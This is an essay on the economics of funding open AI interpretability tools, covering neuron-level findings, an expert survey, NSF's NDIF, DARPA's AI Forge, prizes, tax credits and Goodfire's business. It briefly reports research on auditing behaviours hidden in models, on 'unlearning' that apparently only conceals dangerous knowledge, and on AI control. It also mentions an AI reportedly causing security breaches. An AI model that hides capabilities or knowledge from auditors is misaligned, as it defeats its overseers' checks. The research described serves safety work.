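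Researchers who want to do more interpretability have recently challenged one of the field's main assumptions, that neurons are too muddled to study directly. Each neuron in the relevant layers of a language model adds a fixed pattern to the running calculation, with a strength that depends on the input. Most researchers believed for years that neurons were too muddled, and the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to separate those concepts.

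In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image model with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He blames flaws in the model's design and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, the share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. He presents these claims as a working hypothesis.

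A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model fired for two apparently unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it was adding the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

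This partly answers the objection about BERT, since a neuron can respond to very different sentences and still be doing one job, but it doesn't answer the objection about size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, the whole calculation may still be far too long to read. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the companies knows whether the findings apply to their closed models, whose designs are unpublished.

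Neurons have also had mixed results in practical tests. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they tested generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more helpful for auditing. They helped an auditor find behaviours researchers had hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

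The episode shows the risk of building a large public programme around one method. Every open-weight model already contains neurons, whereas a large collection of autoencoders is expensive to produce. If the neuron findings hold up, a government that had paid for such a collection in 2025 would have reason to regret some of the expense. Computing time and general-purpose libraries would have kept their value, because researchers need them to study neurons too.

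### What experts would do with $10 million

Even useful interpretability research has to compete with other ways of making AI safer. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to compare 105 areas of AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part, about half of them academics. Each person rated only areas they knew about, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), by responding to two statements:

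- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an additional $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76.

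| Area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 12 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
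| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Changing training to make models more interpretable | 27 | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.20 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 55 | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The experts were much keener on checking and using interpretability methods than on inventing more of them. Validation was one of the five areas on which they agreed most closely, while feature and circuit analysis, which includes much of the work on autoencoders and attribution graphs, had the second-widest disagreement. Some raters evidently thought it very promising and others close to useless. The experts' preference for checking methods fits the economic argument, since companies have little reason to pay for replication and shared tests of accuracy.

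The exact ranks mean very little with so few raters. Validation would have fallen from 13th to 18th if one of the seven people who rated its tractability had scored it two points lower. O'Brien and colleagues also couldn't tell how far the raters favoured their own specialities. Some areas are goals while others are methods, which makes them hard to rank against each other. For example, testing models for deception came third, and a good probe might be one way to do it.

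The $10 million test also counts against slow or expensive research. O'Brien and colleagues list understanding how models reason among the subjects that probably need larger, multi-year programmes, because all three raters gave it the maximum score for importance but its average score for tractability was only 3.5. To address the shortage of skilled people, they suggest scholarships and easier routes for foreign researchers to work in the United States. They also want governments to encourage companies to give research groups with little money free access to their models.

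The ratings predate the neuron findings and the agents that helped produce them. Two years of work on features and circuits would now take far less human labour than the raters had in mind, so $10 million should buy more research than it did in early 2025.

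## Ways to pay for open interpretability tools

How much research $10 million buys also depends on how the money reaches the researchers. A government can run a shared laboratory, pay for projects in advance, or pay only after somebody delivers a result. These arrangements differ in who chooses the work, when the money arrives, what the recipient must make public, and how they fail.

### A grant for a shared facility

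In 2024, NSF announced a $9 million facility grant for Northeastern University to build NDIF, the service that runs outsiders' experiments on large open-weight models. The project includes training for graduate students, so some of the money should enlarge the small pool of researchers.

NSF is committing the money in instalments. HigherGov, a website that tracks government spending, has a copy of the award record. The record describes a four-year cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. NSF committed $1.6 million in May 2024 and had raised the total to $6.2 million when the copy was made, leaving $2.8 million of the announced sum still to come. Paying in stages lets officials check progress before they commit more, but it also exposes the project to budget cuts made after its approval.

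NSF chose the facility and the team, but Northeastern's engineers decide which models to load, and researchers decide which experiments to run on them. Officials therefore don't have to predict which interpretability method will succeed. This is an advantage because researchers' views can change quickly, as their views about neurons did within a few months.

The announcement includes a promise to make the project's tools widely available to other disciplines but does not specify a licence. In practice, the team has released its software openly.

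The weakness of this grant is that it ends in 2028, four years after it began in May 2024, while the service will cost money for as long as it runs. Those costs include paying engineers to add new models and repair the software. If the funding stopped, the code would survive, and the group at Ansbach has already shown that outsiders can build a working copy from it. But a researcher without her own processors would again have no service to use, as in 2023.

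NDIF also relies on DeltaAI, a separate NSF project, for computing that its own grant doesn't cover. It could therefore lose its processors even if its own funding continued.

NDIF could continue by charging users. The $9 million, spread evenly over four years, is $2.25 million a year. NDIF reports users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, so a yearly subscription of about $22,500 each would raise the same amount, excluding the cost of DeltaAI. Subscriptions would make the service a club good, easily affordable for a well-funded laboratory but out of reach for a graduate student with no budget. A company or foundation might also take NDIF over, but it would then decide which models to host and who could use them.

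NSF could instead renew the grant, and it recently did something similar for a bigger project. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pools federal supercomputers, cloud credits from companies, datasets and trained models for researchers. According to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a company blog post, NSF launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot and promised no support beyond that. On 1 September 2026, the agency announced a five-year, $35 million agreement to keep it going. Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes the result as a new centre that will help NSF widen access to computing power.

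The precedent is encouraging, but "permanent" here means five years, so the project still has a deadline. The announcement also came at least seven months after the pilot's authorisation ran out. A gap like that matters less for supercomputers than for software projects, whose engineers may take offers from AI companies.

### AI Forge

The US government's newest programme funds projects instead of a facility. It comes from America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, which called for a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". AI control means keeping a system within the limits its operators set, and adversarial robustness means resisting deliberate attacks. The plan assigned the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, to lead the programme and work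 with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that develops tests and standards for AI.

In January 2026, the agencies held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the outcome on 1 June: 15 research challenges, five in each area, which universities would compete to work on. The interpretability challenges, as DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report published with the announcement, sets them out, are to:

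- turn laboratory methods for finding the causes of a model's behaviour into tests that operators can use to predict what it will do
- find out why an AI system failed after a long series of steps, without access to its internals
- automate explanations of text, image and audio models, and keep checking that the explanations are true
- trace how an AI agent sets goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory
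- evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when they know more than the people checking them

Only some of this is interpretability in the usual sense. The challenge about long failures rules out looking inside the model, and the one about science concerns the quality of an AI system's results. The agencies could spend all the money under this heading without funding any tool that reads activations. But the insistence on checking automated explanations matches what the experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues thought most worth funding. DARPA warns that automation alone could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much.

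DARPA's justification is close to Nelson's and Arrow's. It argues that companies neglect some national security problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a slide deck by DARPA's manager for the programme, says "The market will not solve this organically". Neither document gives figures for what companies already spend on these problems.

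Military funding can also be seen more simply, as a customer with unusual needs paying a supplier for a more understandable product. That may be a sensible use of a defence budget even without spillovers, but the public-good argument applies only to work that will be useful outside the armed forces.

### How AI Forge chooses projects

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the programme. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the procedure. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside passes the abstracts to a governing council, which DARPA leads with NSF. The council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Riverside then negotiates the contracts. The winners have 12 months to do the work and then demonstrate it to the council.

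Because each university can submit only one abstract, much of the selection happens within universities. Northeastern, for example, is on the list of participants, so David Bau's group might have to compete with colleagues who work on AI control or security before the government sees any proposal. A university will probably submit the proposal it thinks most likely to win, which favours established professors and topics that are easy to explain in five pages.

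In Marge's slides, the companies also sit on a scientific advisory board whose functions appear to include project selection. This could improve additionality, because the companies know what they have already tried and can warn the council against paying for it again. But they also have an interest in steering public money towards work they would otherwise have to fund themselves, and the council can't easily tell which kind of advice it is getting.

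DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information sent to universities in June, projected several awards each year of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing. Applicants estimate how much computing they need.

None of these documents gives a total budget, but the award sizes allow a rough guess. If "several" means six awards of $1.5 million a year, the programme would spend $9 million a year, excluding computing costs. If a third of that went to interpretability, the field would get $3 million a year, somewhat more than NDIF's average of $2.25 million. With ten awards, the same share would be $5 million. Either amount would matter to university groups, but hardly to a company that trains its own autoencoders with a trillion or more parameters in total.

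Universities responded quickly to DARPA's request, which drew nearly 130 replies. DARPA took these as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are better evidence that universities want funding, because a reply was at most eight pages long and did not commit the sender to anything.

The rules on who can take part are stricter than in most academic research. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. National laboratories cannot join. A nonprofit such as Transluce cannot apply in its own name, though a university may bring in outside partners if Riverside agrees. Because the field is so small, the people these rules exclude would be hard to replace.

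### What AI Forge makes open

In its June request, DARPA told universities they would have to share intellectual property with the other members of the forum, "preferably" under an open-source licence. That wording would have allowed a project to produce a club good, available only to forum members, including the AI companies and the agencies. GovSignals later published answers to applicants that set firmer terms. Projects should use a permissive open-source licence. Apache 2.0 is recommended, and projects need the government's approval to use an equivalent.

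Two gaps remain. First, a team may build on software it already owns and doesn't license openly, as long as it discloses this. An open tool could therefore need a closed component to run, which would make it open largely in name. Second, Marge's slides list "early software releases" among the programme's exchanges, apparently as a benefit for the companies. If so, the companies would see new tools before the public. A head start of a few weeks would do little harm, but the slides don't give a limit.

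Access to models is a bigger question than the licence. The forum offers university teams credits for the companies' most advanced models, and the first cycle provides cloud computing. Credits normally give only black-box access, which is enough to study failures from the outside. To trace causes inside a model, a team would still have to use an open-weight one, unless the company agreed to something like open inference. AI Forge is an obvious place to negotiate such access because it brings together university researchers and companies with closed models, but the published rules don't guarantee any.

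### One year at a time

Marge contrasts the programme's pace with the years that government purchasing usually takes. New calls for proposals should come about every six months, and DARPA revises the challenges as often. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the five interpretability challenges had shrunk to two by the second cycle: predicting failures before they happen and establishing what caused them. The challenge on scientific research had moved to a new fourth area called AI assurance. CAISI had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

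Regular revision makes the programme less likely to buy a large stock of something the field is about to abandon. But the short timelines favour teams that already exist. A year is too short to train a doctoral student, and barely long enough to hire someone and get useful work from them. The June request also included a question for universities about whether they had ever signed a comparable subcontract within 30 days. The money is therefore likely to redirect current researchers more than it adds new ones.

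The programme also has no obvious way to maintain the tools it funds. Suppose a team writes a good library for tracing the behaviour of AI agents and demonstrates it in the twelfth month. The next month, the team's postdocs need new jobs, and the next set of challenges may not cover a second version. An open licence allows other people to maintain the library but provides no money for the work.

It is too early to judge the results. After the first call for proposals, the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The schedule for the next cycle was due on 23 October 2026.

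### Prizes

With grants for facilities or projects, the government pays even if the research fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a fellow in the think tank's programme for new policy writers, lists several alternatives, including prizes, tax credits and purchase commitments. The memo recommends that the White House name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. That would not release money for these or for grants until the budget office told agencies to follow the plan, the agencies requested funds, and Congress approved them.

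A government offering a prize sets the goal, lets competitors choose their methods, and pays only if someone succeeds. It can require winners to release their work openly before it pays them, which is simpler than enforcing a licence on work it has already funded.

A prize has to be large enough to make up for the risk of losing. The hypothetical tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $23 million to everyone together. A laboratory with no use of its own for the tool and a one in four chance of winning would need a prize of $40 million to break even on average. If four such laboratories competed, they would spend $40 million between them on a tool worth $23 million. Most universities and nonprofits couldn't enter, because they can't finance $10 million of work that might never be repaid.

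Prizes make more sense when an attempt is cheap and success is easy to check. If it costs $50,000 to test whether a published explanation of a model is correct, a $200,000 prize would attract a team with a one in four chance of winning. AI agents are making such attempts cheaper. A prize for the best explanation of a model would be much harder to run, because the judges would need a reliable test of explanations, which the field lacks.

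### Tax credits

A tax credit leaves the choice of work entirely to companies. They spend the money first and get part of it back when they file their taxes. The memo suggests credits for companies that do interpretability research or invest in it, and for businesses that adopt interpretable AI.

Let v be the value of a tool to the firm, c its cost, and t the share of the cost that the government refunds. The firm builds the tool if

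v ≥ (1 − t) × c

so the smallest credit that changes its decision is t = 1 − v/c. For a firm that would gain $3 million from the $10 million tool, the refund would have to be 70 per cent. For the manual that costs $1 million and is worth $200,000 to the firm, it would have to be 80 per cent. Ordinary research tax credits are far smaller.

A 20 per cent tax credit would not persuade the firm that gains $3 million to build the tool, because it would still have to spend $8 million. The firm that gains $12 million would collect $2 million for a tool it was going to build anyway. This is the additionality problem, and it arises because a tax office cannot tell the two firms apart. An ordinary credit also doesn't require the firm to publish anything.

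A government could get more for its money by refunding only the cost of tools that firms release openly. Suppose the firm that gains $12 million would lose $1 million of that by letting its competitors use the tool. Without a credit, it would still build the tool but keep it to itself. With a $2 million credit, it would come out $1 million ahead by releasing the tool, and the other firms and the public would gain $20 million. Tax inspectors would have to decide what counts as a release, and a company could meet a badly written rule by publishing code without the trained parts needed to run it.

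### Promises to buy

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a certain quantity of a product that doesn't exist yet, at a fixed price, if it meets a specification. Donors have used one to encourage companies to supply a vaccine to poor countries. The memo also suggests that federal agencies act as buyers of first resort for interpretability platforms, becoming the first customers without waiting for a private market to develop.

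These promises suit products that people buy one at a time. Nobody buys copies of an open tool, so the government would have to promise to buy a service that uses it, such as an examination of a model's internals. Suppose each examination costs an auditor $40,000 in staff and computing, and the government promises to buy 50 at $240,000 each. An auditor who spent $10 million building the tool and sold all 50 examinations would earn $200,000 on each, exactly enough to recover the cost of building it.

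If the tool has to be open, however, a second auditor can download it and sell examinations to the government at the same price. With half the sales, the auditor who built the tool recovers only $5 million, and an auditor who expects this won't build it. The government could reserve the purchases for the builder, or pay for the tool separately and let auditors compete on the examinations. It would then be paying for research through a grant or a contract again.

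### Buying the more interpretable system

The memo's remaining proposal is that agencies buying AI systems for their own use in sensitive work should count it as a cost when a system's inner workings are poorly understood. An agency comparing a poorly understood system at $10 million with a better understood one at $11 million would choose the second if it valued the difference in risk at more than $1 million.

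According to the memo, the preference would require a ranking of companies' interpretability efforts, which is "currently challenging" to define. Requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model might not be enough to rank them either. Standard measures would help, but the memo describes even starting to develop them as "potentially premature".

The same gap affects several of the other proposals. A tax credit for adopting interpretable AI needs a definition of interpretable AI, an advance commitment needs a specification, and a large prize needs a criterion for winning. Grants can do without a precise measure because the people awarding them use their judgement, though that judgement can be wrong. It would therefore be sensible to fund research on measurement first and tie payments to the measurements once people trust them.

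Even with a good ranking, favoring highly ranked companies in government purchasing would not necessarily produce open tools, because a company could rank first with methods it never discloses. A government could make access a condition of sale, so that independent researchers may examine the model's activations while it runs. This would be a stronger form of the memo's proposal that agencies and companies sign research agreements to probe systems for weaknesses. Such agreements give selected experts access, but much of what they found about military systems would have to remain secret.

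### Foundations and British public money

Private foundations already fund work that governments are still designing programmes to support. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is one of those offering grants in 2026. A foundation's staff choose the projects, usually from written proposals, and the foundation pays at the start or year by year. It can fund a foreign student or a six-person nonprofit without congressional approval, and it can require open release in the grant agreement.

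Foundations are also few, and they can change their minds about what to fund. Transluce earns little revenue, so it depends heavily on donors' continued interest. Donors in this field often made their money in technology and may share the industry's enthusiasms, which is a problem if their grants are meant to support approaches that companies neglect.

Public money can displace private donations, just as it can displace company research. If a government gave $3 million to a laboratory that donors were about to support, the donors might give their money elsewhere. Matching grants reduce this risk because the government adds a dollar only for each dollar a project raises from others. However, the government then also ends up following the donors' preferences about what to fund.

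Britain combines several of these methods. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that offers money and computing. Partners including Schmidt Sciences and some companies share the cost, and researchers propose the work. The fund covers many ways of keeping AI systems under human control, so interpretability proposals have to compete with others. That is good if the reviewers are open-minded, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular tool will get built.

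Britain gives its larger sums to institutions. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes the award as a more grassroots approach from a country that cannot match the spending of the big technology companies. The £60m is several times NDIF's grant. The two universities' laboratories will decide how much of it, if any, goes to interpretability. Funding a laboratory for years at a time gives researchers security that AI Forge doesn't and lets them follow up a surprising result, but the government gives up most of its control over whether the public gets open tools or only papers.

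### Paying for maintenance

None of these arrangements is designed to fund an engineer who spends a week making an old library work with a new model. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, funds this kind of work, although not for interpretability in particular. It uses federal money to pay developers for specified jobs, such as fixing security problems or improving documentation, on open software that many other programs depend on.

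Under this arrangement, officials don't have to predict which research will succeed, because they can see which software people already use. The software is also open before the agency pays, so there is no later argument about whether to release it.

Maintenance is also cheap compared with running machines. If a full-time maintainer costs $250,000 a year, NDIF's $9 million would pay two of them for 18 years. They could add support for each new model family to a library such as NNsight, fix the problems the Ansbach group found, and answer beginners' questions.

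Open interpretability tools would do badly if they had to compete with other software for money from a general maintenance fund. A library for encrypting web traffic protects millions of people, while one for reading a model's activations may have a few thousand users. Officials who went by the number of users would be right to choose the encryption library. Interpretability tools would therefore need either a reserved share of such a fund or a fund of their own.

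A maintenance fund could also keep a tool alive after it has stopped being useful, because users of an old library will keep asking for support while its replacement has no users yet to ask for funding. Reviewing each tool when the models it was built for fall out of use would help prevent this. An autoencoder for a model that nobody studies any more only needs to be archived.

### Matching the payment to the tool

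The five layers of supply need different kinds of funding because their costs differ. A library needs a few people for many years, while a set of autoencoders needs a lot of computing power for a few weeks. Access to a closed model depends mostly on the developer's willingness to give it.

| Way to pay | Layer it suits best | Why | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility grant (NDIF) | Computing power | Many researchers share the machines and choose their own experiments | Anything that must outlast the grant |
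| One-year projects (AI Forge) | Published methods | Goals can change every six months | Maintaining code |
| Prizes | Methods and checks with a clear test of success | Pays only for results | Expensive artefacts, small teams |
| Tax credits for open release | Trained artefacts | Companies already have the data and processors | Work that companies don't want to do |
| Advance purchase commitments | Services such as audits | Creates a market before one exists | Open code, which competitors can use for free |
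| Purchasing conditions | Access to closed models | A customer can refuse to buy | Tools for researchers with no link to the sale |
| Foundation grants | New methods and young libraries | Quick, with few restrictions on who can apply | Large computing bills |
| Maintenance contracts | Code libraries | Pays for routine work on tools already in use | Unproven ideas |

Trained artefacts are the hardest to match with a way of paying. A government could pay a facility to train a large set of autoencoders, but they might soon be out of date. Buying a smaller set at researchers' request, or paying companies to release those they have already trained, would risk less money.

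Several arrangements can also support the same tool at different stages. A foundation might pay a graduate student to write the first version of a library, AI Forge might pay her group to extend it to AI agents, and a maintenance contract might then cover its upkeep. But each funder has its own deadlines and criteria for success, and a library can easily lose its only maintainer between grants.

### Small sums in a shrinking budget

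American researchers expect cuts in federal science funding in 2027. NSF's budget has recently been around $9 billion a year, about 4,000 times what NDIF costs a year. A 1 per cent cut would take away $90 million, enough for ten grants the size of NDIF's.

NDIF is so cheap that cancelling it would save almost nothing, and a government could easily protect it or pay for several more. But small new projects are also the easiest to drop, because an agency that has already promised money to thousands of existing projects can save most quickly by making fewer new awards when its budget falls. A 10 per cent cut shared equally would cost NDIF $225,000 a year, roughly the price of one engineer, while a decision to fund nothing new would leave it with no funding once its present agreement ended.

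AI Forge may be better protected because DARPA's money comes from the defence budget. If cuts fall mainly on civilian science, a growing share of public money for interpretability will come from an agency that serves the military. Its challenges already cover what operators need on a mission. A historian who wants to know what a language model has learned about the nineteenth century, or a neuroscientist who wants to use one as a stand-in for a brain, would need to find support elsewhere.

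Cuts would also affect interpretability indirectly. Losing DeltaAI would stop most of NDIF's work, and fewer doctoral places would mean fewer people to hire in 2030, regardless of the interpretability budget at that point. NDIF's agreement ends in 2028, so NSF will have to decide on a successor soon after the cuts would take effect.

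## Who captures the value of publicly funded tools

Economists distinguish creating value from capturing it. A tool creates value if it makes someone better off, and a person or organization captures value by turning part of it into their own income or advantage. If a publicly funded university group writes an open library that saves an AI company $1 million a year in engineers' time, the company captures value that the group created, and the group's income doesn't change.

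### What a company needs besides the tool

In 1986, the economist David Teece explained why inventors often make less money than the people who copy them. In *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, he observes that imitators, customers and suppliers are often the main beneficiaries of a new technology, often because the inventor cannot manufacture it or do the other things that turn an invention into a business. Teece calls what an inventor needs besides the invention "complementary assets". For example, a cook with a secret soup recipe but no restaurant can demand a share of the takings from any restaurant that serves the soup. Once every newspaper has printed the recipe, the profit goes to whoever owns a restaurant on a busy street.

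How much of the profit an innovator can keep depends on what Teece calls the appropriability regime, mainly the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. The maker of an open tool deliberately gives up protection by publishing the code and licensing everyone to use it.

For an interpretability tool, the complementary assets are a model worth examining, the computing power to run it, customers who will pay for the result, and skilled staff. Large AI companies have all of these. A student can read how Google built its probes and try the same method on a small open-weight model for a thesis, but only Google can put the probes into Gemini.

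In Teece's framework, once an industry settles on a dominant design, firms compete mainly on making it cheaply and well, which favours whoever owns the right factories. Interpretability researchers haven't settled on a method, but models and processors will be useful whichever one they choose. The owners of those models and processors can therefore benefit from almost any successful tool without having to guess which one it will be.

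### Dividing $23 million

Suppose a government pays the full $10 million cost of the tool from the earlier example. The five AI firms gain $15 million between them, and everyone else gains $8 million. Society is $13 million better off, but the public loses $2 million because it spent $10 million to gain $8 million.

The firms could reverse this by contributing to the cost. Let V be the firms' total gain, w everyone else's gain, c the cost and k the firms' contribution. The public comes out ahead if

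w − (c − k) > 0, or k > c − w

and the firms come out ahead if k is less than V. Here, any contribution above $2 million, or $400,000 per firm, leaves both sides better off. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Firms pay | Public pays | Firms' net gain | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pays everything | 0 | 10 | 15 | −2 |
| Public breaks even | 2 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
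| Each side pays in proportion to its benefit | 6.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Both sides gain equally | 8.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Firms pay everything | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Every row adds up to the same $13 million. The choice between them is about fairness, as long as somebody builds the tool.

The example also assumes that the firms keep their whole $15 million, but they would pay tax on it if they were making a profit. At the US federal rate of 21 per cent, that tax would be $3.15 million, more than enough to cover the public's loss. Some firms would probably also cut prices to win customers, since all five could cut their costs with the same tool. Price cuts alone would cover the public's loss once they passed on $2 million of the firms' gains, or about 13 per cent.

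The calculation changes if some of the benefits go abroad. Suppose two of the five firms are foreign, and $3 million of everyone else's gain goes to people in other countries. The country that pays $10 million then gets $14 million in benefits, including those to its own three firms, and foreigners get $9 million without paying. The tool is still a good buy for that country, but a finance minister might object to funding benefits for foreigners.

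### Where the gains go

AI companies are the most obvious beneficiaries, and DARPA uses this as a selling point. It says the university projects in AI Forge let companies "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" on "pre-competitive" challenges, which are problems whose solutions would help the whole industry before firms start competing over products. DARPA also offers the companies more credibility in national security and a chance to influence how people verify the next generation of AI systems.

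If a problem really is pre-competitive, every company would gain from the solution, which is a reason to ask them all to help pay.

Tan and colleagues argue that volunteers who contribute tools and tests to open-source AI think they are building something shared, but much of the value goes to large firms that train closed models. They also expect Meta and other companies that release open-weight models to benefit if governments pay to run those models for the public. An open tool attracts more users if it works on a popular model, and companies own the popular ones. In May 2025, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month, compared with 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B, a model from the nonprofit Ai2. A public programme that built tools for the models people used would therefore have made Meta's product more useful.

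Start-ups gain because free tools let them begin work without first spending millions on research. Contrary Research, which analyses private companies for investors, describes one start-up, Wisent, that had raised no more than £500,000 by August 2025 and was selling software for inspecting and changing a model's activations. But public money can also hurt start-ups, because a small firm that charges for access to activations has to compete with NDIF, which provides it free.

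Auditors can use open tools on several clients' models, but only if the clients give them access. Users of AI products may benefit without knowing about the tools, for example when a probe detects an invented legal citation before it reaches a court. If a company charges more for the improved product, it captures part of that benefit.

Foreign developers benefit too, and the gains flow in both directions. Neuronpedia credits the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai with *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of 256 open autoencoders for the American model Llama-3.1-8B. Goodfire's staff in San Francisco have demonstrated their methods on Kimi K2, a Chinese model. According to the podcast notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, they switched a feature for Gen-Z slang on and off while the model ran, without breaking the model's ability to use other software.

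An American grant for a library that works on every open-weight model will help DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as Meta. The US government could prevent this only by keeping the library closed, but then American researchers outside the programme could not use it either.

### How Goodfire makes money from things it gives away

Goodfire, which depends on private investors, has also had to work out how to earn money from open tools. In September 2024, it released a chat interface that let people adjust Llama 3 by turning features up and down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how much of this came from published work. The basic design came from earlier research on autoencoders, most of the training settings came from an update Anthropic published that April, and the training text came from an existing collection of a million chatbot conversations.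 Goodfire added its own experiments and used Anthropic's Claude to label the features.

In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a paid service for reading and changing the features of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It promised at the launch to release the autoencoders behind the service, and later did, but with some omissions. In its notes on the larger model's autoencoder, Goodfire refers anyone who wants the feature labels to Ember's software. Without labels, a user has thousands of numbered patterns and no idea what they mean. Goodfire had also removed features related to toxic content, which safety researchers have to request by email. Users must also accept Meta's licence for Llama.

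The labels were a complementary asset, but others could make their own. Neuronpedia, the free website for exploring models, later added the same autoencoder with automatically generated labels.

Ember was also cheap. Contrary Research lists Ember's prices as 35 cents per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who used the larger model at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed 200 such customers to earn $10 million. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its autoencoder demonstration and its API, the interface for other people's software. NDIF was offering researchers a similar service for free, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

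Goodfire now sells Silico, which is harder to copy. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises it as a platform for companies that train or adapt their own models. Customers have to request access. Its AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, and Goodfire offers to find faults in the model, monitor it in use and guide its training. Goodfire has worked with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. These customers are paying for infrastructure and expertise, and open research makes both more useful.

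Investors evidently think interpretability will be valuable. Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024, then another $50 million less than a year after it was founded. In February 2026 it announced $150 million more, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. These rounds total $207 million, 23 times the grant for NDIF.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million Series A. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. The investment gives Anthropic a way to recover some of the value of research it had published for free. A university whose papers Goodfire used would normally have no such stake. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy makes grants for AI research, invested in the later round.

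OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the start-up's February valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while their staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. It also reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, the former OpenAI researcher behind one of the neuron findings. OpenAI could already read Cammarata's published work and download Goodfire's autoencoders, but it would have had to pay to get the team.

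Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned down the offer and instead agreed in November to place researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to study models during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The agreement also means that a company Anthropic has invested in is helping one of Anthropic's main competitors.

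### Public risk and private reward

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has argued for more than a decade that governments take many of the biggest risks in developing new technology while private firms keep most of the profits. Her best-known example is the iPhone, whose internet access, GPS and touchscreen all drew on government-funded research. She thinks the public should get a return when such investments succeed, for example through royalties or shares in the companies.

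The same objection can be made about interpretability. If a government funds ten new methods at $1 million each and only one works, companies can adopt that one for free. Taxpayers pay for the nine failures, and the companies never have to choose which method to fund.

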